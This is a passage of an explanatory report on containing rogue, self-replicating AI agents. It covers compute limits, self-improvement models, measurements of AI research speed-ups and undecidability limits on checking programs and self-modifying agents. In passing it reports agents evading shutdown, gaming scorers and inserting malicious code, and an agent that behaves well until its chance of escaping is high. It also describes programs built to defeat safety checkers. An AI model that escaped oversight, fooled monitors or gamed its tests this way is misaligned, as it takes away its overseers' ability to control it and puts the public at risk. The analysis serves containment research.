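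Identity checks stop an agent from becoming a paying customer at all. They were one of the main difficulties for the models in RepliBench, and Qu and colleagues still list them among the chief obstacles a year later. But an agent that needs a single GPU may only have to find one careless provider. Stopping agents from ever renting a few powerful chips would be very difficult, because so many legitimate customers want the same amount. Keeping an agent from renting thousands is much easier, which may limit how much power a population of rogue agents could gain.

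### Earlier forecasts

In 2024 METR described rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat. As far as Air and colleagues know, nobody had then shown an AI model breaking into a machine and setting up a complete copy of itself there. Models that anyone can download have since done this many times in laboratories. Researchers have done far less testing of the later stages METR described, which are earning money and evading shutdown for months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both removed replication from the abilities that by themselves trigger stricter safeguards.

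In the "Rogue Replication Timeline", a more specific scenario based on *AI 2027* and posted on the Alignment Forum, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after the release of capable open models, and number about 100,000 by November. Seventy percent of them exist to make money. To reach that number from one copy at the beginning of July, the population would have to double about once a week, nearly three times as fast as in the example with $12 of daily savings.

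The scenario was roughly right about the abilities of open models but not about their spread. As of October 2026, Anthropic had found no fully uncontrolled system that could replicate on its own, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), a Chinese news report on Zhou and Freeman's study. Anthropic expects that slow replicators on poorly protected devices could appear before faster ones that break into well-guarded machines, and that an increase in the slow ones would be a warning.

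## How capable can an agent become without more hardware?

A host can fix how much processor time and memory an agent gets, but this doesn't fully limit what the agent can do, because its ability also depends on software. In a search for one answer among a trillion candidates, a method that checks candidates ten times as fast speeds up the search as much as adding nine identical machines. An agent that keeps finding better methods can therefore become more capable on the same hardware.

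Human developers have already improved what models can do on limited hardware. In Air and colleagues' tests, a small open model on a single A100 beat leading models from the year before. But making that model took far more hardware than running it does. An agent with capped hardware would have to do the research itself, on the hardware it already has.

### A model of the feedback loop

Let S be the level of software, measured so that doubling S is worth as much as doubling the hardware. Let R be all the research that anyone has done on it so far. The standard model links them with one number, r, the returns to research:

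S = R^r

If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles the level of software. If r is 2, it quadruples it.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the research done each month is proportional to S. To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the AI now works twice as fast:

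time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 57 months | 295 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4 months | 75 months |

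At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit within 12 / (1 − 0.891), or about 110 months. At r = 0.8, progress keeps slowing down but never stops.

An r below 1 therefore gives the host more time, but it doesn't make a cap on compute safe. How much more time depends on how long the first doubling takes, since every other time in the table is a multiple of that. If the first doubling took one month, even r = 0.8 would give a thousandfold gain in about two years.

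How long the first doubling takes depends on how much research the fixed machine can do. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a report from the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Their forecast is about companies with large data centres, whereas an agent on one server might do the work of ten people. If a thousand researchers need a year for the first doubling, ten would need about a century, unless they could read what everyone else had discovered.

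### What breaks the model first?

No program can become infinitely efficient, so at r = 1.2 the model must fail before month 110. The assumption that research depends only on the number of researchers will probably fail first. AI researchers usually have to test an idea by training a model with it, and that takes processors too.

A common way to include experiments is to give them a share of the credit. Let a be the weight of the researchers' thinking and 1 − a the weight of experiments:

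research per month ∝ (number of AI researchers)^a × (number of experiments)^(1 − a)

If better software increases the number of AI researchers but the fixed hardware can run no more experiments than before, research per month grows as S^a instead of S, where a is the researchers' weight. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r × a is greater than 1. If researchers and experiments have equal weight, r must be above 2. If experiments have two-thirds of the weight, r must be above 3, and at r = 1.2 each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before.

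Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it halved that amount, the same chips could run twice as many experiments, both terms would double, and the original formula would apply again. So the dispute about compute is partly about whether researchers can learn what they need from small, efficient experiments.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an experiment in which the company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance a method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic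 sells, so the small experiments did not fully replace large ones.

Training time would become a problem later. Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months. If it takes three months and r = 1.2, the thirteenth doubling, nearly seven years in, would have to happen in the time of a single training run. An agent might avoid this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

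Returns could also shrink as the easy improvements run out. Suppose r starts at 1.7 and falls by 0.17 with every tenfold gain in efficiency. After about four such gains, r drops below 1 and the acceleration ends. By then the software is more than 10,000 times as efficient as at the start, so a host that had relied on the cap would have little reason to be reassured that the acceleration was temporary.

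### Estimates of r

The best data come from chess. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is open source, and its developers estimate how much each improvement adds to its Elo rating. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount. It measures research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At 0.83, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, but the estimate is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

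Epoch also made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true). The median was above 1 in all four fields, but each estimate rests on a single data point, an average rate of progress over several years, and none is significantly different from 1. The model is also about how efficiently a finished program runs, but the vision data measure how efficiently programs train, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience they need.

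All these figures are higher than the estimate of about 0.32 that Epoch cites for the United States economy as a whole. At 0.32, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

Researchers at Forethought and Epoch draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Forethought's Eth and Davidson think the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, and they see possible ways around long training runs and compute-heavy experiments. Epoch doesn't think the data strongly support the idea that software progress could keep accelerating without better hardware. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, and Epoch suggests that better hardware may have let researchers explore more complex ideas. If so, some of the past progress credited to research effort came from new chips, and an agent on a fixed machine wouldn't get that part.

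*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that giving experiments two-thirds of the weight cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. It argues that existing data can't settle the question. Its proposals for getting better data include giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress, and measuring how much of what people call software progress comes from better training data.

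### Programs that rewrite themselves

These estimates treat self-improvement as a flow of research and ignore how a program decides which changes to make to itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict rule in 2003. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that starts with axioms describing its own hardware, its environment and its utility function. While it works, it also searches for proofs about itself. It replaces its current program, p, with a new one, p′, only after proving that

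EU(switch to p′ now) > EU(keep running p)

Running p includes looking for something even better than p′, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile.

The rule protects the machine's goal, because the machine evaluates every new program by its present utility function. It also rules out many useful changes, because searching for proofs takes time and most improvements to a real program have effects that nobody can prove beforehand. Even unlimited compute wouldn't fully solve this. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If one of those statements was that a change would be beneficial, the machine couldn't make the change. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

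Newer systems use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own program and tests each new version on programming tasks. It keeps the versions in a family tree and is more likely to modify those with high scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that this is often a mistake, because a high-scoring version can have poor descendants while the descendants of a mediocre one keep improving.

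Their own system therefore judges each version by its whole line of descent:

estimated promise = tests passed by the version and its descendants / tests taken by the version and its descendants

Suppose version A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while version B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 30 of 40. A has the better score, but B and its descendants have together passed 68 percent of their tests, compared with 32 percent for A and its descendants, so the system will usually choose to modify B. On two sets of programming problems, this combined pass rate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later improvement, while the measures used by the older systems had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44.

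The new system's best agent solved 56.67 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. Of two similar systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, one solved 50 percent and the other 53.33 percent. The new system needed less than half as much processor time. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which ran into repeated errors after using 45 percent of its budget.

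The self-improvement changed the program around the language model, GPT-5 mini, but not the model's weights. The improvements carried over to a larger model. When Wang and colleagues ran the finished program with GPT-5 on a related set of problems, it did as well as the best agents designed by people. Still, the score of 56.67 percent is about the same as ROME's and far below those of the best current models, so a better agent program makes up for only part of the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one.

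Wang and colleagues also proved that a system that knew exactly how promising each version was could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs require no resources, that only the final version's score matters, and that the system can repeat every test under the same conditions. An agent that modifies itself while working in the outside world can't undo a bad result and try again. Tests also catch only problems in what they measure, so a new version that solved more programming problems but pursued a slightly different goal would pass. Salib thought this danger would make a careful agent hesitate.

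Anthropic reports much larger gains on a narrower task. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

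Rewriting software alone produced the 52-fold gain, which is between five and six doublings. But an agent can remove a wasted step only once, so a second round of improvements to the same code would be much smaller. The result suggests that ordinary research code contains a lot of waste, but it's less informative about code that a company's best engineers have already spent years refining.

### How much AI research do AI systems do now?

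AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, distinguishes the growing use of AI in AI research from recursive self-improvement, which it defines as the full automation of that research, with no human intervention. AI agents already write code, fix infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge the results. AISI thinks progress could either slow down or speed up.

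OpenAI has published two sets of measurements. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second set came in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without anyone stepping in:

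| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers gave the agents a different mix of tasks in October, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The average also combines very different success rates. OpenAI reported 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers interviewed for the study still complained about the agents' judgment.

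METR found a similar pattern. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates models' time horizons, meaning how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

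The same update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent on a fixed machine would have to choose its own research directions, and these results suggest it would currently do this badly. Anthropic has some evidence that this is changing. It deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction, leaving room for improvement, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended judged the suggestions. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's decision 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and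 64 percent in April 2026.

### What the speed-up implies about labour and compute

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the feedback loop. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

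Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, explained what a doubling of progress would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned in four steps:

1. A model's capability depends on both software and training compute. If the two had contributed equally to progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of two to three times.
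2. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments keeps to its old growth rate, labour must increase by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.
4. After several months of this, the boost to labour might need to be about tenfold.

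Cotra considers the last figure very uncertain, but Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar speed-up of their own, about twelvefold.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much extra labour would help on a capped machine. If experiments matter as much as labour and don't come to need less compute, ten times the labour improves software only about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10). A host that controls the hardware can therefore slow an agent's progress considerably, even if it can't stop the agent from improving.

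Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. Mowshowitz finds it unsurprising, though others didn't foresee the acceleration. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

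All of these companies keep buying chips, which they use both to run agents and to test the agents' ideas. The measurements are good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but they don't provide a value of r for fixed hardware. Anthropic lists shortages of compute and energy among the things that might stall progress, although it thinks a stall is unlikely.

### Is any computer too small to be dangerous?

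If nobody knows how much software can improve, a host might look for a computer too small to run a dangerous program. Some computers seem small enough, such as the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. It has 64 kilobytes of memory and can do about 25,000 arithmetic operations a second. An adult's vocabulary of 20,000 words, at five letters a word, takes up 100 kilobytes without definitions. A physical simulation of 1,000 particles takes up 72 kilobytes if it stores three vectors for each particle at the beginning and end of a step. A program that can neither use language fluently nor model its surroundings in any detail has few ways to outwit anyone, though compression would loosen both limits.

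At the other end, the ten fastest supercomputers can each do at least 60 million billion operations a second, which is probably more than enough for a dangerous program. That is 2.4 trillion times the speed of the Commodore 64, which leaves a range of 41 doublings in how much computing power such a program might need.

Experience with older computers only slightly narrows the uncertainty about how capable an agent can become without more hardware. The Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s, had 8 megabytes of memory and could do 160 million operations a second. Desktop computers had caught up with it by the late 1990s, so almost any programmer has since had access to that much power, and nobody has found a program that turns it into a dangerous agent. Such a program could still exist, since small language models now do many tasks on old hardware that no earlier program could do. Past failures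 by human programmers are also weak evidence about what a much better programmer could write, and a self-improving agent might become one.

Small machines can also work together, as Anthropic's 15 television boxes did. To account for this, the limit for each machine would have to be far below the dangerous level, perhaps a thousand times lower, or the host would have to keep the machines from communicating.

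It is hard to set a generous limit because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of the power of the machine in the earlier search example. Over 20 years of growing up and learning, it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, based on 100 trillion connections each making 200 calculations a second, but he thought this might be too high. If fewer calculations could do the same work, a smaller computer might match the brain.

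A computer may not be able to do what a brain does on the same power. A high-end graphics card for a home computer performs about 73 trillion operations a second, so by Kurzweil's estimate it would take about 270 of them to match one brain, and they would use far more than 20 watts. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years to design the brain, which the 3,500 kilowatt-hours don't account for. But the brain proves that 20 watts can support human intelligence, and Landauer's limit would allow far more computation on the same power. Before calling a 20-watt computer safe regardless of its program, someone would have to show that its chips, unlike neurons, could never support a program as capable as a person.

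## Can anyone tell in advance how far a program is safe to run?

Limiting an agent's hardware does not reliably limit its abilities, so a host might instead try to stop the agent in time. Altair's third claim is that it is difficult to say when the host would need to stop it.

For a program p with a fixed input, the safe run length L(p) is the number of steps p can run before it first performs a given forbidden act, such as connecting to another machine. If p never performs the act, L(p) is infinite.

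Suppose a program counts to 1,000, one number per step, and then connects to another machine. Anyone can see from the code that its safe run length is 1,000, so a host could run it that far and stop. Altair's claim raises the question of whether some procedure could work out L(p) for every program from its code.

### The halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem.

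The proof supposes that such a procedure, H, exists. A program G takes the text of any program as input and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. G loops forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever.

G then receives its own text as input. If H predicts that G will stop, G runs forever, and if H predicts that G will run forever, G stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

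Despite the proof, many programs are easy to predict, such as the one that counts to 1,000. For any program, a partial method is to run it and wait, since anyone who waits long enough will see it stop if it ever does. But a program that is still running after a year might stop in the next second or never stop.

### A puzzle followed by a harmful act

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Turing's result to dangerous AI. They considered a program that runs another computation and harms people if and only if that computation stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given program would do harm could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

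The same argument applies to safe run length. If the inner computation never stops, L(p) is infinite, so a procedure that computed L(p) for every program would reveal which computations stop.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. A short program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and perform the forbidden act if it found an even number that was not such a sum. The program is safe to run forever if the conjecture is true, but otherwise it is safe only until it finds a counterexample. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026.

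A program that searched for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis was in the same position until that month. Because of Alpöge's proof, people can now certify it as safe forever. Turing's theorem guarantees that no single method will settle the question for every program, but it doesn't rule out settling it for any particular one.

A host also cannot calculate a safe waiting time from a program's length. Suppose a computer could evaluate a formula that gave, for programs of each length, a number of steps after which any program that had behaved well so far would always do so. The host could then run any program for that many steps and know whether it was safe. This would again solve the halting problem, which no computer can do.

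Even tiny programs can run for a very long time before they stop. Alfonseca and colleagues cite two examples of Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Turing used in his proof. One, with five internal states, stops after 47,176,870 steps. Another, with six, stops after more than 10^36,534 steps. If someone added a forbidden act at the end of the second machine's run, nobody could run the machine step by step for long enough to catch it.

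### Evidence of harm and evidence of safety

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which of them may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it must back each decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

If a program performs the forbidden act at step 5,000, anyone can confirm this by running it for 5,000 steps in isolation. Running any unsafe program this way for long enough will therefore expose it.

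No form of evidence can show that a program is safe for every safe program. If one could, the gatekeeper could search for evidence of safety and evidence of a violation at the same time. One search would always succeed, so the gatekeeper could sort all programs correctly, which the puzzle programs rule out.

For some other rules, a gatekeeper can't even detect violations. Suppose a program must eventually answer every request. After waiting a year for an answer, the gatekeeper can't tell whether the program is stuck or just slow, and an answer today doesn't show whether the program will answer tomorrow's request.

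Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given set of rules will miss. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that those rules would accept, and performs the forbidden act if it finds any. Reliable rules can't certify the program, because doing so would make it unsafe, so it searches forever and never performs the act. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the evidence. If it is added to the rules as a special case, the same construction produces another safe program that the new rules miss.

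### Does a time limit help?

A host may need to know only whether a program is safe for the next T steps. A computer can always find out by running the program for T steps in a sandbox. Pérez-Acle proved that any checker that is right about every program, including one that only reads the code, must sometimes take about as long as running the program.

To see why, take any checker that reads a program and a limit T, and returns "permitted" or "forbidden". Then write a program, d, that does the following:

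1. It runs the checker on d's own code with the limit T.
2. If the result is "permitted", it performs the forbidden act.
3. If the result is "forbidden", it does nothing more.

A program can obtain its own code, for example by copying it from the computer's memory. If the checker finishes with enough of the T steps left for d to act, its result is wrong either way. It can be right only by taking so long that d reaches the limit first. So

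time the checker takes on d ≥ T / c, approximately

where c is a constant that allows for the extra work of running one program inside another. This holds for computers on which that extra work only multiplies the running time by a constant.

The program d is short because only the number T changes with the limit. Writing down a limit of a trillion steps takes about 40 bits. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was always right. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that searched their code for the forbidden operation.

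Real computers have finite memory, which makes the original question answerable in principle. A program with m bits of memory, including those that record its current position in the code, can be in at most 2^m states. If it receives no new input and hasn't acted within 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Its safe run length is therefore either less than 2^m or infinite. But 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, allow about 2 × 10^90 states. Pérez-Acle proved that an always-correct checker for m-bit programs would take a number of steps proportional to 2^m on some of them. The checker would also need about as much memory as the programs themselves, so it might no longer be able to check an agent that acquired more memory.

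### How often do ordinary programs defeat a test?

These theorems are about the hardest programs. To find out how common such programs are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions each and ran tests of various lengths on them.

Only 1.6 percent of the programs were unsafe. At every program length, the median unsafe program first performed the forbidden act between steps 2 and 6. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

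Longer programs tended to need longer tests, so no fixed test length would be enough for programs of every size. Still, Pérez-Acle concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". A random program is very unlikely to behave well for a long time and then do something forbidden.

The Goldbach program passed every test, up to a million steps. For comparison, Pérez-Acle wrote a similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million, and it failed the test at step 1,001.

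### What changes when the program is an intelligent agent?

Delaying a forbidden act takes almost no skill. One of Pérez-Acle's programs counts down from a number and then performs the act, so if it starts at a billion, it acts after about two billion steps. Random sampling rarely produces such a program, but any programmer or current AI agent can write one in a minute.

In 2021, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. They point out that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is reassuring about software that people write for ordinary purposes, but less so about an agent that can make that effort itself. OpenAI's agents, for example, put a lot of effort into fooling their scorer.

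An agent needs the checker's code to defeat the checker with certainty, as program d does, and it also needs a reason to do so. A host can keep the code secret, though an agent that sees which of its programs the checker accepts may learn to predict the results. Training can have a similar effect without the agent intending it. If developers keep whatever passes a fixed test, they will also keep systems that misbehave only in ways the test misses.

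An agent may also behave well for a long time without setting out to deceive anyone. In the original example, the agent tried to leave its host only if its chance of success was above 62.5 percent. Suppose that chance starts at 10 percent and rises by one percentage point a day as the agent improves. The agent will stay for 52 days and try to leave on the 53rd. Its perfect record until then gives the host little warning, because its decision depends on a chance of success it hasn't reached before. To predict the date, the host would have to know what the agent values and how quickly it is improving.

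Many capable agents will differ from program d because their goals will give them no reason to do anything forbidden. But we can't tell from the random programs how common dangerous agents are, because developers don't produce agents by choosing instructions at random.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

A self-improving agent adds another difficulty, because the program the host checked may not be the one running a week later. The host can set up a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change.

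*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a new version of the agent that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help, even if it is allowed a one-in-three chance of error on each decision. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, but it gives no reason to think the person would judge correctly.

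A time limit solves this problem but creates another. The gate can now run each version for a fixed time and compare the results, but it will miss anything that happens later. Moser and colleagues describe a series of changes that each raise the measured score while reducing the agent's real ability. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the time limit | Solved only after the limit | Never solved | Total solved |
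|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every change because the number of tasks solved in time goes up. None of these versions is trying to fool it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal tasks that the agent used to solve slowly but can no longer solve.

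Even a small chance of error adds up over many changes. A gate with a 0.1 percent chance of accepting each dangerous change has a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one in 1,000 independent dangerous proposals. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that works indefinitely. The chances of accepting a dangerous change must add up to a finite total, and the chances of accepting a good one must add up to infinity. If the gate's error rate started at 0.1 percent and fell in inverse proportion to the square of the number of proposals, the total risk would stay below 0.2 percent forever. But the stricter the gate gets, the harder it is to keep accepting improvements.

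*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers a system that changes itself according to a fixed rule. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no procedure can always determine whether a program's next change will alter its safety. The paper concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

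That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which rules out only a method that works for every program. People may still be able to prove that a particular series of changes is safe. For example, a program's first version might print 1 and stop, its second might print 2 and stop, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that no version will connect to another machine.

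### Building programs that people can check

CSER made the same point about Alfonseca and colleagues' argument. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have similarly proved that a particular operating system does what its designers specified. A computer that can run any program can still run a predictable one, which counts against the argument in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that, by Turing's theorem, any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably.

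Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting AI systems to programs that people can verify. They rejected this because a superintelligent machine would need an unrestricted programming language, and the state of the world as its input, to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. CSER replied that even an AI that surpassed people at every task they routinely face wouldn't need to run arbitrary programs. But current coding agents do write and run programs in unrestricted languages, and much of their usefulness comes from this, so a host that required a more limited language would make them less useful.

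Another proposal is to build systems that always stop. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out that a standard neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. If the input has a fixed length of n bits, someone could in principle check all 2^n possible inputs, but 1,000 bits would require about 10^301 checks. They therefore suggest a filter that examines each output as the system runs and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

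Gumbau Mezquita objected that this kind of check covers only one fixed machine, while a system that modifies itself may move to a larger one. Any computation that halts uses a finite amount of memory, so deciding whether a program would ever do harm on a finite machine of any size is the halting problem again. The objection matters less if the host can keep the agent on one machine.

The filter has a more immediate weakness when the system's output is itself a program, because no filter can always determine correctly whether a program is safe. It can avoid letting unsafe programs through by blocking everything it can't verify, but it will then block some safe programs too.

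The author of a program could supply a proof that the program is safe. The host then only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. This is called proof-carrying code, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies a similar rule to its own changes. As Moser and colleagues explain, a gate that requires proofs never accepts a bad change if its rules of proof are reliable, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. AI systems' recent success in mathematics could make such proofs easier to obtain. An agent could write the proof for its own next version, and the host could check it without trusting the agent.

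Pérez-Acle puts these compromises into one formula. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the set of programs that the host is obliged to admit, and A the set that it actually admits. The host needs

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which means that A contains every program in O and nothing outside P. If the host must admit every safe program, O equals P and the task is impossible. But if O contains only programs of a simple form, such as those that load a number and return it, the host can check for that form and admit nothing else. The verifier that Linux uses for extensions to its core works in a similar way, by rejecting any extension it can't prove safe.

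The drawback is that the host turns away some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a rule that admitted small finite models of programs only if they contained no forbidden operation anywhere, even in parts that would never run. The rule accepted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. More careful methods did much better on a set of 483,641 short programs. They classified 98.2 percent of them, all correctly, and left the rest undecided.

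Drawing up such a list would be much harder for agents based on language models. Searching a network's weights for a forbidden instruction would be useless, because the agent's actions depend on how those billions of numbers process the text it reads.

### What counts as a forbidden act?

All these results assume somebody has already specified the forbidden act. Alfonseca and colleagues simply gave their program an operation called HarmHumans. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in his proofs is a specified event and not a model of harm. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty with their filter would be defining what it should accept.

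The agent that tried to insert malicious code during AISI's test did much of its work by posting messages, which people do all day. The host could easily have enforced a ban on all posting, but that would also have prevented useful work. To ban only malicious code, the host would have needed to recognise it, which requires predicting what the code will do when somebody runs it.

The safe run length depends on which rule the host chooses. Suppose an agent posts a harmless question at step 200 and malicious code at step 9,000. Its safe run length is 199 steps under the broad rule and 8,999 under the narrow one. The larger number is more useful, but only if the host can apply the narrow rule correctly.

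Harm can also come long after the act that causes it. An agent might upload a file at step 500 and shut down, and another program might run the file a week later. If the rule covers only what the original agent does to other machines after the upload, the agent's safe run length is infinite, no matter how much damage the file causes.

Pérez-Acle suggests writing requirements about things a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed record before it acts. A finite log can confirm that the program met such a requirement, but not that it will never do a particular thing. However, a signed record shows only what the program reported beforehand, and the action may still be harmful.

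### Examining an agent may mean running it

Altair worried that trying to find out whether an agent was friendly might itself set the agent free. The theorems give this worry some support. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that a test for harm must not cause harm, so it has to simulate the program in isolation. Pérez-Acle's result on time limits implies that, for some programs, no perfectly reliable check would take much less computation than such a simulation.

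The examination is then only as safe as the isolation, which failed in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A simulation also shows only how the agent responds to simulated input. An agent that reads websites or talks to people will receive different input outside the sandbox, and its safe run length may also differ.

Isolating a program would not protect simulated people who can suffer, which is Altair's example, because the harm would happen inside the simulation. A host that ran the program to check whether it was harmful might cause the suffering that the check was meant to prevent. Altair saw the same risk in any test of whether an algorithm is a person, because the test might have to run part of the algorithm or model a person for comparison.

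Checking a proof avoids both dangers because the host can do it without running the agent. But someone must first find the proof, and that may involve running the agent to learn how it behaves.

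## What limits are set on running such agents, and do they hold?

No procedure can work out the safe run length of every program, so people who run agents have to set limits without knowing exactly where the danger begins. They can build some limits into the agent's task and base others on tests or company policy. Governments could impose further limits.

### Caps on steps, time and money

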